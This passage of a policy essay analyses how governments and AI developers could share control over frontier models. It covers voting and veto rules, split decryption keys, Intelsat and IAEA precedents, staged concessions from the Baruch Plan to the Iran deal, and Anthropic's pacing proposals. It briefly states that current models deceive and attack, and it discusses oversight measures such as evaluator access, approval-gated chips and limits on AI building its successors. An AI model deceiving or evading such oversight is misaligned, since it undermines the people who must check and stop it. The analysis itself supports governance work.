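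The design works worst when C is right about a danger and A and B dismiss its warning, perhaps because they profit from the model. A and B can restart the model after two weeks. C can warn the public and withdraw its own ministry, but it can't protect people elsewhere. Letting C extend the stop alone would solve this but bring back the veto, because a voting rule applies the same way whether a government is right or obstructive.

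Governments therefore have to rely heavily on the evidence, so evaluators should keep their access during a stop. The UK AI Security Institute lost its access during the Fable shutdown, so if governments had been about to vote on an extension, it could not have finished its tests in time to inform them. Governments could also make stops less drastic, for example by halting further training and barring new customers while letting hospitals keep using the model.

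The American controls on Fable lasted 18 days. Under the 14-day rule, they would have lapsed on 26 June unless another government had supported them. This requirement would have given foreign users some influence through their own governments. But the rule would have worked only if Washington had also promised not to bypass it using export law.

### What split keys can and cannot do

A government with a vote on releasing a model might want assurance that the others can't ignore the vote. The parties could provide this by encrypting the model's weights and dividing among themselves the secret key needed to read them.

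The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. For a threshold of two, it uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Country A receives the point (1, 10), B receives (2, 13) and C receives (3, 16). If B and C combine their points, they can see that the line rises by 3 at each step and trace it back to 7 at *x* = 0. B alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the vertical axis anywhere.

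A threshold of three uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher thresholds use more complicated curves. Real systems use enormous numbers and do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so the size of a share gives no clue to the secret. With a threshold of k, any k − 1 parties learn nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have.

Splitting the decryption key protects the weights only until someone uses them. Chips need the decrypted weights to run the model at a practical speed. If those chips are in A's data centre, A can copy the weights the first time B or C helps to unlock them, and after that it needs nobody's permission. B and C could destroy their shares of the key, but A would still have its copy. The developer presumably also had an unencrypted copy during training, and the others would have to trust that the developer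 had deleted it.

Split keys can therefore control who opens a stored model, such as a backup or one the parties have agreed not to use yet, but they can't be used to stop a model that is already running.

Three countries could instead split the model itself into three parts, with A holding parts 1 and 2, B parts 2 and 3, and C parts 1 and 3. Any two countries would have the whole model between them, but each alone would lack one part. They would run the model by passing intermediate results between their data centres, which would make it slower. But two countries could also send each other their missing parts, and each would then have a complete copy.

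A more promising approach uses chips that decrypt the weights only inside a protected area and need fresh approval every few hours. To stop the model, the parties would withhold the next approval. The threshold matters here as well, because any one country could stop the model if all three must approve, but not if two approvals are enough. Everyone would also have to trust the company that made the chips, and the country that houses them would have plenty of time to try to break into them.

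### The IAEA Board and the Security Council

Governments have used several of these voting rules in practice. The table compares three bodies, one of which changed its rules substantially.

| Body | What a substantive decision needs | Who can decide alone | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | Usually a simple majority, with one vote per member | Nobody | Nobody |
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes, with no permanent member against | Nobody | Each of the five permanent members |
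| Intelsat from 1964 | A majority of votes cast; on listed matters, 12.5 votes beyond the largest member's | The United States, on ordinary matters | The United States |
| Intelsat from 1973 | Two-thirds of the votes and at least four governors, or all but three governors | Nobody | Nobody |

The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has 35 members. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, largely for their advanced nuclear technology, and the member states elect the other 22. The leading nuclear countries therefore reliably get seats, but they have no more votes than other members.

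On 4 February 2006 the Board voted by 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against but could not block the decision because no member has a veto. The decision still came three and a half years after an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site in August 2002. The Board prefers consensus, and Britain, France and Germany spent much of that time negotiating with Iran.

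The IAEA's Board can find that a country has broken its commitments, but it depends on the Security Council for sanctions. In 2006 all five permanent members of the Council voted on the Board to report Iran, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. In June 2011 the Board reported Syria by 17 votes to 6, with Russia and China against, but the Council took no action. The majority could still put the finding about Syria on record because Russia and China had no veto on the Board.

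Each permanent member of the Council has far more power than an elected member, although each has one vote. If every member votes yes or no, a winning combination needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. There are 848 such combinations, and all of them would lose if any permanent member switched to no. An elected member's switch would defeat only the 84 in which exactly three other elected members are in favour. The Banzhaf index, which is a member's share of all these decisive votes, is therefore about 16.7% for a permanent member, roughly ten times that of an elected member.

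The great powers would probably not have joined the United Nations without the veto, and the United States and the Soviet Union also quarrelled over the veto when they discussed the Baruch Plan for controlling atomic energy. The United States and China seem unlikely to accept a body that could stop their models over their objections. But even in the Security Council, any nine members can decide a procedural question, such as what to discuss. An AI body could similarly let a majority send in evaluators and publish findings, and limit vetoes to decisions to stop a model.

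The Council has also arranged for a veto to restore sanctions instead of blocking them. In 2015 it lifted its sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear deal, but they would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of a serious breach unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to do so, which meant Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany complained of a serious breach in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China rejected their return as unlawful.

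Governments could do the same with a frontier model by giving it a licence that expires unless they renew it. A government with a veto could then block renewal but could not use the veto to keep a dangerous model running. One government could also end a safe model's licence this way, so the arrangement would suit very dangerous models better than a model that processes benefit claims.

### How the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat

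Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran communications satellites, is an unusual case in which the dominant member accepted less power. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes it as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

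Under the interim agreement of 1964, each member's votes matched its share of the investment. According to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the United States had 61 of the 100 votes, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%. An ordinary decision needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could win alone, which gave it all the power on the Banzhaf index and the other 18 founders none.

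The other members could still have blocked a meeting by staying away, because it needed members with at least 8.5 votes besides the largest member's. Decisions on 14 listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, also needed 12.5 votes beyond the American ones. Britain and France could supply those votes together, but neither could alone.

The European members had 30.5 votes and the other allies had only 8.5, so Europe could block a listed decision if it stayed united. But on some of these matters, if the committee hadn't decided within 60 days, the requirement fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5, exactly the number that Canada, Australia and Japan had together. Forethought reports that the United States had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

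A voting threshold that falls over time breaks a deadlock, but it also favors whoever can wait. That may be acceptable for a satellite budget, but it would be a bad rule for releasing a frontier model, because a majority in a hurry could let the deadline pass without answering the evaluators' concerns.

The founders' shares shrank as more countries joined, but the agreement capped the newcomers' combined share at 17%, so their arrival could not reduce the American share below about 50.6%. According to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This may mean that the members usually agreed, or that the others saw little point in voting against a country that could outvote them.

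The United States also had control beyond its votes because COMSAT, the private company that represented it, managed the whole system. COMSAT prepared the budgets and recommended which satellites to build, so it shaped most proposals before anybody voted on them. It had ordered the first satellite before the interim agreement existed. A committee that oversees a frontier model would have a similar problem if the developer wrote the test plans and the committee only approved them.

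The definitive agreement, which took effect in February 1973, limits any governor to 40% of the votes on the board and divides the excess equally among the other governors (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). For example, if a member's use of the satellites entitled it to 50% of the votes on a board of 20, it would cast 40%, and the other 19 governors would each gain about half a percentage point.

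The 40% cap alone would have left the American veto in place, because a substantive decision normally needed two-thirds of the votes and the other members would have had only 60%. But the agreement also let all but three of the governors pass a decision, however few votes they had. A member with 40% therefore needed three other governors on its side to block a decision. To pass one, it needed at least three others who together held nearly 27% of the votes. COMSAT also lost the job of manager, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

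Forethought explains that the United States made this exchange knowingly. It wanted a system quickly, before the Soviet Union could claim a success or an American company could build a network that served only rich countries. It also cared most about early decisions, such as the type of satellite. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so US allies accepted a weak position at first in return for a promise to renegotiate.

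Sharing control of satellites was easier than sharing control of AI would be. The United States controlled the rockets, so its allies could not realistically build a rival system at the time, and armed forces set up separate satellites for their own secrets. Model weights, unlike satellites, can also be copied, so a member of an AI project that copied them during the interim period would lose little if its votes were later reduced.

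Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* adapts the Intelsat design, partly to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The plan would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to decide everything alone if every decision needed only a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, the United States would need nearly 15% of the votes from other members, but it would still have a veto unless the founders also copied Intelsat's second route.

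Forethought also thinks the United States might not make the same exchange over AI. A government that expects its lead to shrink may give up future votes to get an agreement now, but one that expects AI to widen its lead has less reason to do so.

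## Which comes first, the checks or the concessions?

The other members of Intelsat accepted American control in 1964 and then waited more than eight years for the United States to give it up. Governments are less patient when the technology could destroy them. Each wants to check what its rivals are doing before making concessions. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over which should come first in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

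### The American and Soviet plans of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented the American plan on 14 June. Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet plan five days later.

In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed a new international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, and license and inspect the rest. One of its first tasks would be to find out how much uranium and thorium each country had. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working and punishments for violators were in place. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Baruch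 said control would come in successive stages, but he didn't say how many there would be or when the United States would dispose of its bombs.

Gromyko put the ban first. The United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) would have banned making or using atomic weapons and required countries to destroy existing ones within three months of its taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council would handle the exchange of scientific information and check that countries obeyed the ban, and the veto would still apply. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from the time, records Gromyko's argument that no country or group of countries could keep the secret of atomic energy indefinitely.

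| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | International control, with an early survey of uranium and thorium | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States disposes of them once control is working | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Punishment of violators | Under international rules | Under each country's own laws |
| Veto | None over punishment | Applies to all atomic matters |

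### How each order left one side exposed

The Soviet Union would have taken most of the early risk under Baruch's plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan as containing a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and thorium deposits at the start, while the United States gave up very little. The United States could then have abandoned the process and kept both its bombs and what it had learned.

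Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, complained about this at the time. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its raw materials, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

Inspections could also have shown American bombers where to go. The Soviet Union had good reason to fear this, because several American generals and writers argued in the late 1940s for attacking it before it had a bomb. Meanwhile, as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* objected, the United States could have kept making bombs through most of the transition.

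Gromyko's plan would have exposed the United States instead. The Americans had sent most of their soldiers home after the war, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies in Europe. Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime research, warned that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. If the Soviet Union had then vetoed the inspections, the United States would have had much less to bargain with.

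Destroying the bombs wouldn't have completely removed the danger. An American delegate pointed out in 1947 that the nuclear fuel mattered more than the weapon around it, since a country that kept the fuel could build another bomb. Without inspectors, nobody could have known whether a country had done so.

The public argument was mostly about the veto, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider strategically unimportant. If a great power had broken the treaty, the only real punishment would have been war, and the other countries could have gone to war despite a veto. But Baruch had told Americans that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

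The two sides also had to settle who would declare a stage complete. The majority on the Commission wanted the Commission to do it. Ten of the 12 members voted for a report based on Baruch's proposals in December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, so the Soviet Union could expect countries friendly to the United States to outvote it on when each stage was over. A careful sequence of stages would not have reassured it under those conditions. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought that any international authority would probably be American in practice.

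### Whether a better order would have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks failed for so many reasons that changing any one of them would not have been enough. Stalin probably wouldn't have accepted international control on any terms. In August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have abandoned it. By mid-1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had for the talks, and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

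Under any timetable, inspections thorough enough to convince the United States that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme would also have revealed more than the Soviet Union could safely show. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, concludes that by early 1947 the plan had no chance of being adopted.

The Soviet Union did soften its position on whether the ban or the controls should come first. According to documents published by the Wilson Center, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies in November 1946. In January 1952 the Soviet Union proposed that the ban and the controls take effect at the same time. On paper this settled who went first, but the two sides still disagreed about what inspectors could do inside a country, so order was evidently not the only obstacle. By 1952, however, both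 countries had the bomb, so this tells us little about whether a simultaneous exchange could have worked in 1946.

The case doesn't show that order is unimportant. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that it is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. They also say a deal would have been easier if the two countries had been equally strong. With equal arsenals, both could have given up the same thing at the same time. The dispute over order arose largely because they had different things to give up, bombs for the United States and secrets for the Soviet Union.

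American officials also disagreed about how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. Bush and the chemist James Conant estimated three or four years, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought 20 years more likely. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Anyone who believed Groves had little reason to make early concessions, and a government that overestimates its lead in AI could make the same mistake.

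In 1946, before Baruch's appointment, a group of experts working for the State Department proposed spreading the international authority's plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the authority collapsed. This would have helped whether the checks or the concessions came first. A joint AI project could similarly spread its data centres among its members, so that each would depend less on the others' promises. This wouldn't prevent a member from copying the model's weights, but it would stop any one member from keeping all the computing power.

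### Why small steps help

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling suggested dividing a risky exchange into parts. He imagined two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did, but each is afraid to pay first. If they take turns making small payments, each can test the other without risking more than one payment.

Suppose governments A and B each promise a concession that makes the giver worse off by 100 and the recipient better off by 150. If both keep their promises, each gains 50.

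If they exchange everything at once and B cheats, B receives 150 and gives up nothing, so it is 100 better off than if it had kept its promise. B has a reason to be honest only if A could later respond to cheating by withdrawing a continuing benefit, such as supplies of advanced chips or access to A's test results. The value of that benefit to B, V, has to be at least 100.

Now suppose they divide the exchange into ten equal steps. Each step means giving up 10 and gaining 15, and A stops as soon as B skips one. Skipping a step saves B only 10, and B also loses a gain of 5 on every later step. At the tenth step there are no later gains to lose, so V has to be at least 10 to keep B from cheating. That is also enough at every earlier step.

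If V is zero, neither A nor B has a reason to take the tenth step. Both know this beforehand, so neither has anything to lose by skipping the ninth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so the plan fails from the start. Small steps reduce how much continuing benefit the two governments need, but they still need some.

So far A has noticed cheating immediately. If A finds out *d* steps late, B can skip *d* + 1 steps before A reacts. In the ten-step plan, V must then be at least 10(*d* + 1).

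| Number of steps | Cost of each step | V needed if A notices at once | V needed if A notices one step late | V needed if A notices three steps late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Slow audits therefore require smaller steps or a larger V. But smaller steps don't help much if the governments also take them more often. Suppose an audit takes three months and the ten steps are a month apart, so V must be 40. If the governments switch to 20 steps two weeks apart, the audit lags by about six steps, and V must still be 35. If they keep the steps a month apart, V falls to 20, but the exchange takes twice as long. The V they need depends on how much each side gives away before it can find out what the other has done. OpenAI took about two months to understand its agents' behaviour in 2026, so governments that took a step every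 week could take many more before they had checked the first.

The steps needn't be equal. With V at 10, B would honour a last step that required it to give up 10. It would honour a step of 15 before that, because by cheating it would lose both V and the gain of 5 from the last step. By the same reasoning, the step before that could be 22.5, and the one before it 33.75. These four add up to 81.25, so one opening step of 18.75 completes the exchange in five steps instead of ten.

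The last concession should be small, because by then little is left to enforce it with. Baruch's plan instead saved the largest American concession, the bombs, for the end, when the Soviet Union would already have given up its secrets.

### Starting small with a stranger

In the calculation, each government knows what the other has to gain, but real governments are often unsure whether a rival wants lasting cooperation or is waiting for a chance to cheat. The economist Joel Watson studied this problem in papers from 1999 and 2002. In his model, partners begin with little at stake and raise the stakes as they learn about each other. He showed that two partners who both want to cooperate can do so this way, however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

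A patient cheat might behave well until the stakes are high. The partners therefore have to either raise the stakes slowly enough that waiting isn't worthwhile or rely on checks that would catch the cheat later.

Dean Acheson, who oversaw the State Department's work on atomic energy in 1946, also saw the first stage as a test. If another country showed bad faith, the United States would go no further. A test of this kind should require little of every country, but the Soviet Union would have had to reveal some of its most closely guarded information in the first stage, while the United States gave up little.

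Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews (2000) studied people who contribute to a shared project over time and cannot withdraw what they have put in. They found that patient contributors can finish the project, or nearly finish it, even though each would prefer the others to contribute. A bonus for completing the project helps because it gives people a reason to make the last contribution. In the example of governments A and B, V has the same effect.

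Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas (2002) studied two parties that can increase their cooperation but never reduce it. Each can punish the other only by refusing to make the next concession, so each step must be small compared with the gains still to come. As those gains run out, the steps shrink, and in many cases the parties never reach the level of cooperation that would be best for both.

Governments that want to complete an agreement therefore need a benefit that continues after the last step and that each can withdraw from the other. Test results that they produce jointly every few months would be one such benefit. A single payment at the end would not work, because the recipient would then have no further benefit to lose.

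### Steps that nobody can undo

Some concessions, such as handing over a model's weights, can't be taken back or usefully divided into small steps. If A sent B the weights in ten parts, the first nine might be worth little to B, and the tenth would complete the model.

Suppose handing over the weights accounts for 90 of the 100 that each government gives up. Dividing the other 10 into tiny steps then achieves very little. If the weights come last, V must be at least 90. If they come first, V must still be at least 85, because the remaining steps add a total gain of only 5.

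Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if someone can prevent or limit it before the point of no return. If A is transferring model weights to B, B's security and the rules on using the model would therefore have to be checked before A sends the file. A could learn from a later audit that B had broken the rules, but it couldn't take back what B had copied.

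An irreversible step can be a good one. A country that destroys a missile can't use it again, which is what its rival wants. The country can also destroy its missiles a few at a time and stop if the other side stops. Handing over model weights is riskier because it gives the rival a new capability instead of removing one of the country's own.

The safest alternative is usually to give access that the owner can withdraw. A could let B's evaluators test the model on A's computers for a month, then decide whether to continue. B would learn less than it would from the weights, and would have to trust A not to substitute a different model. But A could extend access gradually, which it couldn't do with the weights.

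Inspections are also partly irreversible, because inspectors remember what they see. If the Soviet Union had revealed its uranium deposits in 1946, leaving the agreement wouldn't have made them secret again. The same is true of an AI company that shows its training methods to a foreign government's evaluators. If checks are to come before concessions, they should reveal as little as Belfield's challenges to idle chips would.

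### When a step changes who is stronger

A step can also break an agreement by making one party so strong that it no longer needs to keep its promises. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in papers published in 2004 and 2006 that two governments may choose conflict even when both know that a deal would leave them better off. This can happen if power is about to shift quickly and the rising side can't commit to not using its new strength.

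Suppose A and B have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. If A refuses to cooperate now, it can secure 70 each year but loses 20 once, for a total of 120. If A cooperates, B will become strong enough to take 90 next year, leaving A with 10. Even if B gives A all 100 this year, A gets a total of only 110.

B could promise to take less next year, and if it did, both would do better than if A refused. But once B is stronger, it will have no reason to keep the promise, so A refuses now.

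If cooperation instead made B strong enough to take only 60 next year, A could receive up to 140 over the two years. The two governments could then reach a deal, because a smaller change in power leaves enough to compensate the side that is losing power.

Suppose B and C send chips and engineers to A to build a shared AI model, and A promises them an equal say once it is finished. If the finished model gives A a large lead in research or cyberattacks, A may no longer need their chips or engineers. Even if A made the promise sincerely, B and C have to consider what A's government will want to do afterwards. They would be safer if their voting rights took effect before training began, and if A still needed something from them to run the model.

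Dividing the shift into small steps helps only up to a point. James Fearon, another political scientist, studied countries that bargain over things that also affect their future strength, such as territory. He found that a country can avoid war by making one small concession after another, each better than fighting, and eventually have almost nothing left. For B and C, agreeing every month to let A train a slightly more capable model could have the same result. They would need to decide in advance how large a lead was too large, and keep the means to stop before A reached it.

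### The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles

In December 1987, forty-one years after Baruch's speech, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on an order that worked for both when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the two rivals let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

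The main steps overlapped:

1. Each side listed its missiles and where it kept them.
2. In the first three months after the treaty took effect in June 1988, inspectors visited the listed sites to check the numbers.
3. Both sides destroyed their missiles in batches over three years, while the other's inspectors watched.
4. Inspectors could return at short notice until 2001, and each side stationed a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories.

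The Soviet Union and the United States destroyed 2,692 missiles by the deadline, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many, but it never had to destroy them all before finding out whether the United States would follow, and either side could have stopped if the other did.

The treaty also avoided the large shift in power that troubled both sides in 1946. Each country still had thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so it wouldn't have been defenceless if the other had hidden a few medium-range missiles. This made small errors in the inspections easier to tolerate.

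Even so, both governments worried about what inspectors might see. The United States had asked for inspections anywhere in the Soviet Union at short notice, but dropped the demand in 1987, partly because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to sensitive American sites. The final treaty mostly limited inspections to places on the agreed lists. This protected secrets but left each side to rely on satellites and spies to monitor unlisted sites.

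The order worked well while the two sides were destroying missiles, but the treaty failed much later. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials later said that Russia had probably begun developing it by the mid-2000s, a few years after the inspections ended. Russia denied the charge and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles. The treaty's dispute commission had no neutral member to decide between them.

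The United States announced its withdrawal in February 2019, Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty ended that August. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, had built many missiles of the banned kind. In the terms of the calculation, the delay in detecting a breach had grown from weeks to years, and the treaty's continuing benefit had shrunk.

### The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran

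The agreement between Iran and six world powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) followed a different order because the two sides were making different concessions. Iran would limit its nuclear programme, and the other countries would lift sanctions.

Iran and the countries negotiating with it started with a small exchange. In an interim deal of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20% and began to dilute or convert its existing stock. In return, it received $4.2 billion of its frozen money in instalments, some of which depended on progress with the dilution. If Iran had broken the deal, the other countries could have withheld the next payment.

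The full agreement of July 2015 required Iran to act first on a much larger scale. Before the main sanctions relief, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed these steps on 16 January 2016, and the sanctions relief began the same day.

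The six powers were well protected against Iranian cheating during these months because they gave up very little before the IAEA reported. They could also restore UN sanctions through a procedure that no veto could block. An outside agency judged whether Iran had met the conditions for the next stage. This was an improvement on 1946, when the proposed judge was a commission whose support the United States could usually expect.

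Iran had less protection against a broken American promise. No agency certified that sanctions relief was reaching Iran's economy, and many foreign banks stayed away because they feared the American sanctions that remained. An American president could also restore the lifted sanctions by signing an order. Iran's main safeguard was that it could reverse some of its own steps. It had stored many of its centrifuges instead of destroying them, and its scientists still knew how to enrich uranium.

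President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. He objected that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to break them one at a time, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the UN sanctions returned that September.

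Requiring Iran to go first had guarded against Iranian cheating, but the United States committed the first major breach, which more inspections in Iran would not have prevented. When the two sides discussed reviving the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran wanted a guarantee that a later president wouldn't leave it again, and American officials said they couldn't bind a future administration.

A country in Iran's position could instead ask for benefits that it would keep even if the other side left the deal. Under the interim deal, Iran received money in instalments and could keep what it had already received. In an AI agreement, a country that opened its data centres to inspectors could ask for chips in stages, and each delivery would be hard to take back. The country could also accept the chips and then expel the inspectors, so each delivery would have to be small enough that the supplier could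 accept losing it.

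## How developers' commitments are being staged, and who certifies each step

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA decided whether Iran had done enough for sanctions relief to begin. AI developers have also started to offer their commitments in steps, mostly since September 2026, but in many of these plans the company itself decides whether it has kept its commitment.

### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) divides a slowdown into three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries agree to safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

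Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone in a serious way, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models do both, and he believes another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Evaluators come first because a company can't rely on a rival's promise to slow down unless someone inside the rival can check it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei saying that evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Anthropic offered to open itself up first, which asks much less of its rivals than Baruch asked of the Soviet Union, which he wanted to open up before the United States gave up its bombs.

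Amodei also writes that the steps don't have to be taken strictly in order. Governments can therefore talk to China before every American company has admitted evaluators, as they have already begun to do. But finishing one step doesn't oblige anyone to start the next, so no company has to limit its progress even if embedded evaluators work well. In his outline, Amodei has evaluators check safety practices but names nobody to decide when the second or third step is complete.

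It is also unclear what a company would have to slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the plan but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that only withheld capabilities from the public could still use its best model internally to build the next one.

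The third step has four levels, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on SALT, the American and Soviet talks that capped long-range missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. It adds that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. Belfield's challenges to idle chips couldn't show whether a data centre was training AI or answering questions either. So even if both countries agreed to a speed limit, nobody could yet certify that either was keeping it.

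### What Anthropic added in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (a model building its successor with no human involvement), and pacing of the frontier.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, the speed limit would be a waiting period required by Congress. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. That agency would be a real certifier, since a developer couldn't proceed on its own judgment alone.

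Anthropic has also taken three actions without waiting for a law:

- It will keep each new model that advances the frontier out of research on more capable models for 14 days. Safety research is exempt.
- It has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.
- It has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse.

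In mid-September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* objected that no company had yet named a model it would delay. Anthropic has now named one, but it also decides when to resume training, since it will extend the delay only if it isn't satisfied with its own progress by January.

The 14-day wait ends on a fixed date, whatever anyone has learned about the model by then. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it hopelessly short. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off, in which case six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

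A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. A 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capabilities research about 8% of the time if a new model arrives every six months, and half the time if one arrives every four weeks. But even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, and a 60-day wait would allow six. Anthropic's older models can also continue the research during the wait.

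The proposed duties to assess risks and audit models raise the question of who would do the audits and who would decide whether a risk report was good enough. Mowshowitz asks this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he supports independent audits of the reports. He sees embedded evaluators as a partial answer, but thinks they have received less access than the companies promised, as in OpenAI's pilot.

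### Publication, then a contract, then a law

Rosenbacke and colleagues order their steps by how many people have to agree. A laboratory can take the first step alone by publishing who can stop a decision and a record of its major decisions. It also publishes how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team needed to complete a review whose contents were fixed before it started.

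Rosenbacke and colleagues intend the comparison to reveal what they call review debt, which builds up when a company starts on a new model before it has answered serious questions about the last one. They don't treat the comparison as a measure of safety, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. The company would also publish a rule stating what must be finished before its next major step. Any wait would then end when the review did, which is a better test than a fixed 14 days.

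The second step is a contract that gives an outside supervisor the power to stop a few listed actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents operate outside a test environment. The third is a law, which is needed because a company facing an expensive stop could leave the contract or move the work abroad. American banking developed in a similar order. Banks in the New York clearing house accepted inspections and the risk of expulsion while the country had no central bank, and statutes took over later.

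An independent body of five to seven members would judge whether each company's published answers were complete. No member could come from a laboratory or fund it judges, and no contributor could provide more than 20% of its money. Only a majority of the other members could remove a member. These rules would protect the body's appointments and budget better than most of the AI proposals do, but the body doesn't exist, and it wouldn't judge whether any model was safe. Three of the paper's authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they might gain if the proposal were adopted.

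Companies might also stop after the first step. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect every laboratory to express support and most to publish something, though much of it will be impossible to check. They also expect investors to conclude that somebody has dealt with the problem.

The table compares the steps. The fourth column names whoever decides that the step is complete or that the next may begin.

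| Step | Who moves first | What is checked | Who decides | Reversible? | If rivals don't follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Whether a company follows its safety practices | Evaluators report, but the company decides what to do | Yes, by ending access | Anthropic goes ahead alone |
| Amodei: coordination among democracies | Companies, with government support | Common standards and limits on progress | Nobody named in his outline | Yes | Regulation would have to bind the unwilling |
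| Amodei: global coordination | The United States and other democracies | Depends on the level of agreement | Nobody named in his outline | Yes, but a lost lead may be hard to regain | Export controls stay in place |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Whether a new model works on capabilities research | The calendar | Yes | Rivals can use new models sooner |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic | Its security and alignment work | Anthropic | Yes, but not the lost weeks | Rivals gain at least six weeks |
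| Audited risk reports, by law | Congress | Developers' claims about risk | Unsettled, as Mowshowitz points out | By changing the law | The law binds them within its reach |
| 60–90 day wait, by law | Congress | The new model, before it helps build another | An agency can extend the wait | By changing the law | Foreign developers can continue |
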